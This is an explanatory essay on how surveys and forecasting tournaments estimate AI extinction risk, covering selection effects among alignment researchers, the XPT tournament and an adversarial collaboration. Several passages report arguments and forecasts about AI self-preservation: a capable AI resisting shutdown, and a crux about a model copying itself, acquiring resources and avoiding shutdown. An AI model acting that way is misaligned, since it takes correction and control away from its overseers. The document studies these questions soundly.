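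A broader guest list could have moved the median in either direction. More academics would probably have lowered it, while more people from MIRI or the pause campaign would have raised it. The number of attendees who answered but refused publication is also unknown, and the organisers acknowledged that this could bias the results too.

A survey from May 2021 shows how much the choice of respondents matters. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, wrote to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, the funder Open Philanthropy and two university research centres, and to some who had recently left OpenAI. Forty-four replied. Bensinger asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them wanted. The median answer was 30% and the mean was 40%. The mean was 80% among respondents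 from MIRI and about 21% among those from OpenAI.

In a survey the previous year, 75 people from a wider range of organisations, including some of the same ones, were asked a similar question.

| Survey | Respondents | Outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 75 | Existential catastrophe due to AI, including misuse | 10% | 23% |
| Bensinger, 2021 | 44 | A drastically worse future because AI doesn't do what its deployers want | 30% | 40% |
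| Summit, 2026 | 59 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% | 34% |

Bensinger's survey produced a higher figure than the 2020 survey, even though the 2020 question was broader, covering misuse as well as AI that doesn't do what people want. Part of the explanation may be that MIRI staff made up about 19% of Bensinger's respondents who gave an affiliation, compared with 2% in the 2020 survey. But Bensinger's mean is still 28% when MIRI staff and everyone who gave no affiliation are left out. The 2020 survey's answer format may also have made low answers seem more normal, because it listed 14 probabilities below 10% and only two above 90%. Bensinger also suspected that some respondents gave him higher answers because they knew he was very worried.

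Bensinger, who worked in the field, had expected at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations to put the risk from too little safety research above 10%. Of the 19 such researchers who responded, only 11 (58%) did.

### How selection could produce a worried field

Selection could account for a gap as large as the one between specialists and other researchers. As an invented example, suppose there are 10,000 AI researchers who haven't studied the risk of extinction. They have different hunches about it, and the more worried they are, the more likely they are to move into alignment.

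| Hunch about the risk | Researchers | Chance of entering alignment | Entrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6,000 | 0.1% | 6 |
| 5% | 3,000 | 1% | 30 |
| 30% | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| All | 10,000 | 1.36% | 136 |

The mean among all the researchers is 0.6 × 1% + 0.3 × 5% + 0.1 × 30% = 5.1%. Among the entrants it is (6 × 1% + 30 × 5% + 100 × 30%) ÷ 136, or about 23%. The median rises even more, from 1% to 30%. A survey of the new field would show much more concern than a survey of AI researchers in general, even though nobody has learned anything or changed their mind.

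The result doesn't depend on assuming a hundredfold difference in the chance of entering. Suppose the chance is proportional to the hunch, so that someone who says 30% is six times as likely to enter as someone who says 5%. The mean among entrants is then the average of the squared hunches divided by the average hunch, which is 98.1 ÷ 5.1, or about 19%.

The specialists may still be right. If the true risk is 30%, alignment has attracted the researchers with the best judgement. But the agreement among those 100 entrants is not extra evidence, since most of them joined the field because they already held that view. Their opinion deserves only as much weight as their reasons for holding it justify.

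### How study could produce a worried field

The opposing argument is that people who look into the subject become more worried, and are right to. Alignment researchers argue that a capable AI with almost any goal would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Somebody new to the subject may assume that people could always switch off a misbehaving AI. If the researchers' argument is sound, people who understand it should give higher estimates of the risk than people who have never heard it. The field would then be worried even if the people who joined it had not been worried beforehand.

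Some evidence suggests that hearing the case for concern raises people's estimates of the risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers of 89 people before and after they heard Nate Soares, the president of MIRI and a co-author of the paper, argue that advanced AI threatens human extinction. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then took objections from a moderator and questions from the audience. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. The average increase in that group was 12 percentage points. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

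So an hour or so of argument can make newcomers more worried, at least in the short term, but this doesn't show that years of study do the same. The audience heard one advocate, and some may have felt pressure to agree. Before the talk, people who knew a lot about the subject were about as worried as people who knew little. If concern rose steadily with knowledge, the more knowledgeable people would have been more worried. But the similarity could be a selection effect again, because newcomers who weren't worried had little reason to come.

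### Do doubters know less about the arguments?

Field tried to find out whether AI experts who doubt the danger are simply unfamiliar with the arguments for it. Field sent the survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had written papers for NeurIPS. The rest included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of Field's LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that supported the work. The survey received 111 replies, a response rate of about 10%. About two-thirds of respondents were academic researchers, and 16% worked in industry.

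Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, and the answers tended to go together in two patterns, which Field calls worldviews. The first, AI as a controllable tool, combines the beliefs that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. The second, AI as an uncontrollable agent, combines the beliefs that sufficiently advanced systems will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. These patterns are correlations between beliefs, so they don't show that experts divide neatly into two camps, and many people may hold some beliefs from each.

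People who leaned towards the tool view were less familiar with alignment research. Only 21% of all respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. (The abstract describes this group as having "heard of" the idea, but the detailed results don't support that wording.) Among respondents who were familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. Field concludes that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

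The evidence for this is fairly weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so differences in familiarity account for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. The handful of safety researchers in the sample might be responsible for most of the correlation, because they know the terms and are much more worried than everyone else. If they rated their familiarity two points higher than other respondents on the five-point scale, and the answers had a typical spread, they could produce a correlation of nearly −0.2 by themselves. A better test would be whether the correlation holds among the other hundred or so respondents.

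People can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. Just over half of respondents agreed that self-preservation and control drives will emerge in advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, although most of them hardly knew the term. Some of the doubters had objections that learning the terminology wouldn't resolve. One wrote that the current approach can't lead to general AI, and another that today's language models have no motives or objectives of their own.

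Even a strong correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and worrying about AI would fit both explanations. Learning about the concept may have convinced some experts that AI could be dangerous. But experts who were already worried had more reason to read papers that use the term, and those who find the subject silly probably won't read them through. The worried experts may also have been more willing to answer an email about AI safety.

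Field also ran a small experiment that avoids this problem. Each participant was randomly given one of four short texts, so any difference in how opinions changed would have come from the texts. Three were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a magazine article about preventing misuse of AI that didn't mention extinction. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but too little to rule out chance. With 87 people divided among four texts that took under five minutes to read, only a very large effect would have been visible, and the result is little evidence of what a year of reading would do.

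### A parallel with philosophers of religion

The philosophy of religion raises a similar puzzle. *Religious beliefs and philosophical views* (De Cruz, 2018) brings together three surveys in which 60% to 73% of philosophers of religion believed in God or leaned that way, compared with 12% to 24% of other philosophers. Perhaps the specialists know the best arguments and most philosophers have underrated them, or perhaps people who believe in God are more inclined to study the philosophy of religion.

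De Cruz asked 139 philosophers of religion why they had chosen the subject and whether their beliefs had changed. Eighty-five were theists, and only 11 of those had previously been atheists or agnostics. About 44% said that their upbringing or religious identity had drawn them to the field. This is good evidence that most of the theists were believers before they became experts, though the survey relied on people's memories and on volunteers who had seen it on a mailing list or blog.

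In an analysis reproduced by Pearce in *Philosophy 101 (philpapers induced) #8*, Adriano Mannino argues that expertise, if anything, favours atheism, and that nobody should be impressed by the number of theists in the field. In an earlier count of De Cruz's results, about 12% of respondents had moved towards atheism or agnosticism and 8% towards theism.

That second step is doubtful, because many more people started out as believers and so could lose their belief. In the final figures, 17 people had gone from belief to non-belief and 13 the other way. Undoing those changes gives roughly 89 theists and 50 others at the start, so about 19% of the theists lost their belief and about 26% of the others gained one. The difference is small enough to be chance, and some people changed their minds before they had specialised. But the figures don't show that expertise favours atheism.

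Counting changes of mind among alignment specialists could lead to the same mistake. If nearly everyone arrives worried, most of those who change their minds will become less worried, even if the evidence supports concern. It is more useful to compare the share of initially worried specialists who become less worried with the share of initially unworried specialists who become more worried.

The parallel is limited because many philosophers of religion were raised with their belief, whereas few people are raised to expect human extinction from AI. Many alignment specialists who were worried before they entered the field had probably already read the arguments they went on to study, so they could be both already convinced and well informed. It then matters what convinced them, because a sound argument is a good reason to worry, while having friends who all share the worry is a poor one. People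 often encounter both at once.

De Cruz doesn't think that self-selection discredits a belief by itself. Learning that your upbringing led you to a subject is no reason to abandon your views on it, unless you have independent reason to think your upbringing made you unreliable. A narrow range of options is more worrying. De Cruz compares it to choosing carefully among three answers to a puzzle, then discovering that someone had torn out the page listing 27 more. Philosophers of religion mostly weigh Christianity, or a generic belief in one God, against a scientific worldview without gods. The complaint about the Summit's guest list raises a similar concern. If most people in the room share one picture of how AI could go wrong, or how people might prevent it, other possibilities may get little attention however well everyone reasons.

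### Doubters select themselves too

If worried people move into alignment, average worry among everyone else should fall. The effect is tiny for a group as large as machine learning researchers. In the invented example, the departure of the 136 entrants lowers the mean among everyone else from 5.1% to about 4.9%. The effect could matter more in a small group, or in one that a large share of the worried people had left.

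The effect on the quality of the arguments is probably greater. People who think AI could cause extinction may spend years developing the case for concern and answering objections, while those who think the idea is nonsense usually work on something else. A newcomer will therefore find a detailed literature on one side and short dismissals on the other, whichever side is right. The best case for doubt may not exist yet, because the people who could write it are working on other things. Specialists who say they have answered every objection may be right, but most of those objections came from people who hadn't put much work into them.

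That should also make readers wary of low estimates. A researcher who dismisses the danger after an hour's thought hasn't studied it. Machine learning researchers are also self-selected, since someone who expected advanced AI to kill everyone might not want to help build it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* mentions career choice as one reason AI researchers' estimates could be too low. So it would be a mistake to treat the wider field's estimates as a neutral baseline and any higher estimate as biased.

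Critics sometimes add that alignment specialists have a financial interest in the danger, because their jobs depend on other people believing in it. The same argument applies to AI developers, who profit if people believe the danger is small. The Summit's respondents also don't seem to have been simply promoting their own field. They leaned slightly towards spending less on the risk that misaligned AI takes over, and only 15% chose technical safety research when asked to name up to three areas that most needed significantly more resources. They were much keener on preventing people from using AI to seize power, and 43 of the 59 wanted more resources for it. However, some of them may work on that problem, and it had featured prominently in the event's memos.

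### What would tell the explanations apart

The most useful evidence would be a record of what people believed before they entered the field. Fellowships and doctoral programmes could ask every applicant for an estimate of the risk, then ask again some years later. If selection explains the specialists' concern, those who join the field will already be worried when they apply, and their estimates will hardly change. If studying the risk explains it, they will start with much the same views as other researchers and become more worried over time.

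Both explanations may well be partly right, and the records would show how much each contributes. Suppose AI researchers in general put the risk at 5% on average, new alignment researchers put it at 15% when they start, and the same people put it at 25% five years later. If other researchers' views hadn't changed in the meantime, half of the 20-point gap would come from who joined the field and half from what happened to them afterwards.

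Something other than learning might still have caused the later increase. A programme with more good applicants than places could draw lots and follow both the winners and the losers. Both groups would have wanted to join, so a lasting difference between them would come from taking part. But taking part means spending a year among worried colleagues as well as reading about AI. Researchers could try to separate the two effects by checking whether people who study the same material in a sceptical department change their minds as much. It would also help if committed doubters studied the subject at length, as in one project that brought sceptical and concerned forecasters together.

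The views of people who leave matter just as much. Imagine that 100 people join the field, all of whom put the risk at 15%. After five years of study, half have gone up to 25% and half down to 5%, so the average is still 15%. Then 40 of the less worried half leave for other work, along with 10 of the more worried half. The 50 who remain have a mean of 21%. Even if a survey of current specialists had records of their beliefs at entry, the rise from 15% to 21% would look like the average effect of study. Correcting that impression would require surveying the people who left, but the only ones any of these surveys targeted were the few former OpenAI staff on Bensinger's list.

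## Does a record of accurate forecasting carry over to extinction?

Superforecasters earn the title by predicting world events more accurately than others do, whether or not they worry about AI, so the group shouldn't suffer from the selection effect that makes alignment specialists' answers hard to interpret. But their record consists of forecasts about events very unlike human extinction.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock identified superforecasters during government-funded forecasting tournaments as the people who answered questions most accurately over a year or two. Ezra Karger, research director at the Forecasting Research Institute, gave examples of the questions in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024): who would win a foreign election, what gold would cost, or whether protests would break out in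 a particular country.

The Brier score is a common measure of forecasting accuracy. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an event happens, someone who gave it 80% scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, and someone who gave it 30% scores 0.49. Lower scores are better, and luck mostly averages out over enough questions.

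The Brier score separates 30% from 80% very well, but it barely changes between one small probability and another. The median forecast for extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. If an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 0.38% scores about 0.00001 and a forecast of 3% scores 0.0009, so this eightfold difference in probability changes the score by less than a thousandth of a point. A forecaster could misjudge rare events for years and still have an excellent record. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that most evidence on how to forecast comes from questions whose true answer is between 20% and 80%, and that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events.

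### Four months of argument

The XPT, the tournament behind the 0.38% and 3% medians, brought superforecasters together with people who knew the subjects. From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other areas of existential risk worked through the same questions. The organisers had spent about six months on definitions, and the one for an AI-caused catastrophe ran to three pages, so the participants were at least disagreeing about the same thing. The tournament had four stages:

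1. Participants made forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters and experts joined teams of experts, and they revised their forecasts after discussion.
3. The organisers combined teams from the two sides, and participants revised again.
4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and made any final changes.

Every participant estimated the chances of extinction and catastrophe from several causes and also received a random selection of 45 shorter-term questions. Participants had to explain their reasoning and could earn bonuses for explanations that persuaded others. Together they wrote more than five million words of explanation. Hadshar gives the final medians for AI.

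| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 people left | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The relative gap between the experts and the superforecasters is smaller for later dates. The experts' estimate of the probability of extinction is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 37 times for 2050 and eight times for 2100. So the two groups seem to disagree partly about when AI will become dangerous, not only about whether it will.

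The two groups also seem to have roughly agreed on how often a catastrophe would lead to extinction. The superforecasters' extinction figure for 2100 is 18% of their catastrophe figure, and the experts' is 25% of theirs. Dividing one median by another is crude, but it suggests that the groups mainly disagreed about whether AI would kill a tenth of humanity. Different views on how hard it would be to kill the last survivors, the problem the RAND researchers studied, can't explain much of the eightfold gap between their extinction forecasts.

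The superforecasters expected AI to keep advancing, though more slowly than the experts did. Their median date for an advanced AI system, which the tournament defined by a long list of abilities, was 2060, compared with 2046 for the experts. They expected AI to have written three New York Times bestsellers by 2050, while the experts expected this by 2038. The groups disagreed much more about how such systems would affect the world. The experts gave a 25% chance that the global economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave it 2% to 3%.

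The superforecasters took the risk from AI seriously even though they gave it a low probability. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or 100 new researchers, among the existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters put nuclear weapons ahead of AI only when dividing a hypothetical $50 billion in a world where nobody had yet spent anything on these risks.

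### Why so few people changed their minds

Four months of discussion hardly changed either side's views. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing evidence methodically. They find it less surprising if people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, especially on questions so distant that they will never be proved wrong. In support, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones.

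Some participants blamed the format. In the discussion below the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), one recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, then usually waiting more than a week for comments, by which time they no longer remembered the details well. They knew their teammates mostly as a dozen anonymous usernames. Another participant had never known a discussion in comment threads to change anybody's mind, and kept wanting to set up calls. Among the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so many of the people best placed to explain the dangers had left before the end.

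### Who the experts were

The experts had applied to take part, and two analysts sorted them into fields using their publications and work histories. About 42% of all the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Existential risk from AI is a prominent cause in that movement. The share among the 29 or 30 who answered the AI questions as AI experts may have been higher or lower. Neither Hadshar nor the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement gives the number who worked on AI safety, so the 3% is hard to interpret. It could be the view of machine learning researchers who had thought hard about the subject for four months, or of a group containing many alignment specialists. If the group did contain many alignment specialists, 3% would be surprisingly low, given the 25% median at the Summit on Existential Security.

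One commenter suggested that agreeing to debate human extinction with strangers was a more unusual decision for an expert than for a superforecaster, who already does similar things in their free time. The experts who joined might therefore be unusually open to unorthodox ideas. This is plausible, but nobody tested the participants' personalities.

Experts and superforecasters also disagree about nuclear war. Nuclear experts put the chance that it causes extinction by 2100 at about 0.55%, roughly seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%. For natural causes such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, both groups gave almost identical figures of about 0.004%. Karger takes this to show that the experts weren't just more pessimistic about everything. Geology and astronomy supply a long record of the natural risks, but there is no such record for the risks on which the two groups disagreed.

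### Scoring forecasts that nobody can check

Nobody would be alive to collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, and a prize for correctly predicting survival to 2100 would come too late to motivate forecasters. For dates after 2030, the organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave a probability and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, scoring better the closer those predictions were. Someone who privately put the chance of extinction at 5% could score very well by correctly predicting that superforecasters would say 0.4%, whether or not 5% was a good estimate.

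The idea is that someone who understands both sides' arguments should be able to predict both sides' answers. Some evidence also suggests that people who predict others' answers well make more accurate short-range forecasts. In the XPT, the people who scored best on this gave much lower chances of extinction. Superforecasters in the top fifth put the chance of extinction from any cause at 0.4%, and those in the bottom fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. For extinction from AI alone, the median estimate was 0.088% among the 16 best-scoring superforecasters and 0.24% among the five best-scoring experts.

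In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the XPT's forecasts of engineered pandemics, Matt Clancy treats this pattern as a reason to trust the lower estimates. But Hadshar points out that the superforecasters scored better because they were better at predicting what other superforecasters would say. They were no better than the experts at predicting what experts would say, and superforecasters are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts together.

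A correlation like this could also arise without anyone having special insight, because people tend to assume that others think roughly as they do. If every participant predicted that everyone else agreed with them, those with typical answers would score well and those with unusual answers would score badly. Since most answers about extinction are low, the worst scorers would mostly be the worried people. Karger and colleagues did find that strong believers in AI risk overestimated other participants' long-range AI forecasts. This could mean that the believers misunderstood the opposing case, but it could also happen if they assumed that other people were more like them. In either case, reciprocal scoring can't detect a mistake that nearly everyone shares.

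### What had come true by 2025

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The institute analysed these questions in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, published that September, and summarised the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. The clearest case was the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

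| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions on long passages of text | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Dividing the probability that experts gave a result by the probability that superforecasters gave it shows how strongly the result favours the experts' picture of AI progress. For the Olympiad, the ratio is 8.6 ÷ 2.3, or about 3.7. Multiplying the ratios for all four results gives about 65, but this assumes that the results were independent, and much the same improvement in language models was probably behind all of them. If the four results amount to one surprise, the ratio is between two and four, which is some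 evidence for the experts' picture but not enough to overturn a strong prior opinion.

Professional forecasters also underestimated AI progress by a wide margin in a 2021 contest described in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). They expected the best MATH score to reach 12.7% by June 2022, and many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that experts underestimated progress by even more than forecasters did, the reverse of what happened in the XPT. So we can't safely conclude that AI experts are generally better at predicting AI.

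The XPT's experts did worse than its superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines removed about 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts had expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

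Across all 38 questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no difference in accuracy between superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields. Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have placed them around the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But individual forecasters from either group did not beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming that current trends would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen.

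A good accuracy score may not show that a forecaster can judge the risk of extinction. Someone who assumed that nothing ever changes would give extinction a probability of zero every year, and would have a perfect record on that question until extinction happened.

The check also found that the most accurate forecasters did not hold different views from the others about long-run risks. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. If accurate forecasters had been mostly relaxed or mostly worried about AI, that would have been some reason to share their view. But how well someone forecast events up to 2025 gives almost no indication of how worried they are, so it can't be used to choose between 0.38% and 3%.

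### How much the missed milestones matter

The superforecasters' poor results on AI milestones do not necessarily discredit their estimate of extinction risk, because the milestones bear only on how quickly people build capable AI. In a follow-up survey described by Hadshar, participants estimated the risk of extinction assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labour, had arrived by 2070.

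| Extinction estimate | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| From AI by 2100, with no assumption about AGI | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The estimates made without assuming AGI differ from the tournament medians because only some participants took the survey. By these figures, correcting the superforecasters' expectations about technology would raise their estimate roughly fourfold, to 1%, which is still only half the experts' estimate without assuming AGI. The superforecasters might go higher if they had to assume AGI by 2030, since society would have less time to prepare. But most of their disagreement with the experts evidently concerned what happens after AGI arrives, which a mathematics contest does not test.

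More of the XPT's questions will have answers in 2030, though the extinction forecasts won't be much easier to judge. Superforecasters gave a 99.99% chance that no AI catastrophe would happen by then, and experts gave 99.65%. If none happens, the ratio of those probabilities, 1.003, would barely favour the superforecasters. A question about AGI should be more informative. The question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has long written about advanced AI, will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

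### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried participants

One possible reason for the XPT's stalemate is that participants had too many subjects to cover and too little contact with each other. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which had also run the XPT, ran a smaller project on AI alone. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes this project, an adversarial collaboration in which people who disagreed worked together to find out why.

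The sceptical side had nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned side had 11 domain experts, whom the organisers found through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, the project's funder. Both sides spent eight weeks reading background material, making forecasts and debating in writing and on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, and the median concerned participant put in 31.

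They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% at the end, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics' arguments had little to do with that fall. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

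The organisers had chosen people who disagreed strongly, so these numbers don't describe superforecasters or AI experts in general. The project is more useful as evidence about the causes of disagreement. Field had suggested that doubt about AI risk might come largely from unfamiliarity with the research. That doesn't fit these sceptics, who spent more time studying the subject during the project than their opponents did and could summarise the opposing arguments well. Eighty hours is much less study than a career in the field would involve, but Karger saw no evidence that 1,000 hours would have brought the groups together.

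The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning events by 2030 that would change their estimates a lot. Suppose a concerned participant starts at 25% and thinks some reassuring event has a 20% chance of happening. The participant's estimate would drop to 6.2% if it happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. The average of the two, weighted by how likely each is, must still be 25%.

One of the best cruxes was whether independent testers would find, before 2030, that an AI model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median sceptic thought this only about 1% likely, but would have raised their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. The concerned participants would have become less worried if it didn't. The organisers calculated that settling the question would, on average, narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between the two groups by only about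 1.2 points, so different expectations about events before 2030 seem to explain very little of the disagreement.

### Agreement over a thousand years

Much more of the disagreement was about the long run. Both sides thought AI would probably outperform people at over 95% of economically important mental work by 2100 (the median probability was 90% among sceptics and 88% among the concerned). But the concerned participants expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics' median date was 2450.

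When the organisers extended the horizon to 1,000 years and broadened the question, most of the gap disappeared. The median sceptic put the chance that AI would cause at least one of several disasters at 30%, and the median concerned participant put it at 40%. The disasters included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in people's average rating of their own well-being below 4 out of 10. A sceptic could therefore reach 30% by expecting widespread misery that everybody survives, so the figure is not an estimate of extinction risk. Still, the sceptics did not think AI was safe. One of them wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

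The 0.12% and the 30% come from the same 11 people, so a journalist could quote either as the sceptics' view of how dangerous AI is, and a reader who saw only the 0.12% would not guess that the 30% existed.

The project also found differences in outlook that had little to do with AI. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. They were also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with several steps. The sceptics doubted that such arguments help much in forecasting, and wanted evidence of AI systems doing dangerous things.

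### Base rates and unprecedented events

These outlooks reflect a disagreement over base rates, which are how often something has happened in comparable cases. Good forecasters commonly start from a base rate, then adjust for whatever is special about the case. This works very well for natural disasters. Humans have existed for roughly 300,000 years. If natural causes had a 1 in 100,000 chance of wiping them out each year, their chance of surviving that long would have been only about 5%. The true risk is therefore probably lower, at less than 0.1% a century.

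Nobody has experience with AI that is far more capable than people, so a forecaster has to decide which past cases are comparable. The base rate is close to zero if AI is compared with other new technologies, none of which has wiped out humanity, but alarmingly high if it is compared with the arrival of more intelligent species. Both comparisons are reasonable starting points with obvious faults. Earlier technologies such as steam engines couldn't make plans, and AI systems depend on people for electricity, whereas early humans had no such dependence on the species they threatened. The forecast depends largely on which comparison the forecaster chooses, and a good record of forecasting elections doesn't show that they can make this choice well.

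The best argument for superforecasters is that they have learned from seeing how their forecasts turned out. Clancy argues that a superforecaster who is too optimistic about the world will lose points and learn from it, while a specialist in catastrophes may go through a career without such feedback. People who are gloomy by temperament may also be more likely to become specialists. Clancy finds a hint of this in the XPT. The third of participants most worried about AI gave a 0.14% chance that asteroids, volcanoes or other natural causes would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, while the least worried third gave 0.01%. Worrying about AI is no reason to worry about asteroids, so the general outlook of at least one of these groups must be affecting its answers to both questions.

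That evidence is suggestive, but the outlook can't explain everything, because the experts as a group gave nearly the same figure as the superforecasters for extinction from natural causes. Perhaps temperament affects forecasts most when there is no past record to correct it. If so, it could mislead superforecasters as well. Most of their questions have been about a world in which dramatic change is rare, so a habit of expecting little change would have served them well. The same habit may explain their poor forecasts about the Mathematical Olympiad.

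Experts' forecasting records are not reassuring either. Clancy cites a study in which specialists forecast biological attacks by various groups from 2013 to 2022. Their estimates implied about 1.2 attacks at the low end, 2.75 at the midpoint and 5.4 at the high end, and there seems to have been one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. In that analysis, experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from earlier predictions that had already failed.

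Clancy is about 75% confident that the superforecasters are right and the experts wrong, mainly with extinction from engineered pandemics in mind. Sarma and colleagues see no empirical basis for preferring forecasting skill to subject knowledge on AGI, or the reverse. For extinction from AI, their position seems to fit the evidence better. In the XPT's accuracy check, published after Clancy wrote, the superforecasters did no better than the experts overall and did worse on AI.

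Not all accurate forecasters agree with the XPT's superforecasters. A commenter on the tournament named two others with strong results in a yearly public contest, the forecasting group Samotsvety and the website Metaculus, and noted that both gave higher estimates of AI risk. In the figures Hadshar collected, Metaculus users put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1.9%, five times the superforecasters' median of 0.38%. Two examples don't prove much, and the commenter who chose them also leaned towards higher estimates.

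Researchers could at least test whether superforecasters are good at judging small probabilities. They could ask for forecasts of many unlikely, unrelated events whose outcomes will soon be known, such as particular bank failures, epidemics and coups. One group might give each of 100 such events a 3% chance, and another might give each 0.38%. The chance that none of the events happened would be about 5% if the first group were right and 68% if the second were. A group that did well over several hundred questions would have shown that it can judge small probabilities accurately, at least for events like bank failures and coups.

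## Do economists and other social scientists belong among the experts?

Suppose the same AI system could help somebody make a dangerous pathogen in two countries. In one, the company that owns the system has to convince a regulator that its safeguards work, laboratories check who is ordering DNA, and hospitals report outbreaks within days. The other country has none of this, so it is in much more danger. Machine learning researchers study what the AI system can do, while economists, political scientists and other social scientists study the firms, states, regulation and emergency response that differ between the two countries. In the four-link breakdown of extinction risk, social scientists' expertise matters most for whether institutions fail to stop the harm.

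The reasons forecasters give for their answers also suggest that social science is relevant. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes a survey of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of experts from several professions whom the institute has questioned regularly since 2025. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster AI progress is more dangerous because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether an AI disaster would ever kill a tenth of humanity, and some expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to take protective measures first.

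The survey also asked when the US, the UK or the EU would first restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave this a 50% chance by 2030. Those who expected it later argued that governments usually regulate how people use a product, not whether a company may release it, and that voluntary restraint by companies substitutes for state action. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The order didn't count because Anthropic had already released them, but few people could have foreseen it from technical knowledge alone.

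*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gives a more practical reason for including social scientists. Most earlier surveys of AI experts recruited people who had published at AI or computer science conferences, but policymakers also consult economists, company staff and think-tank researchers.

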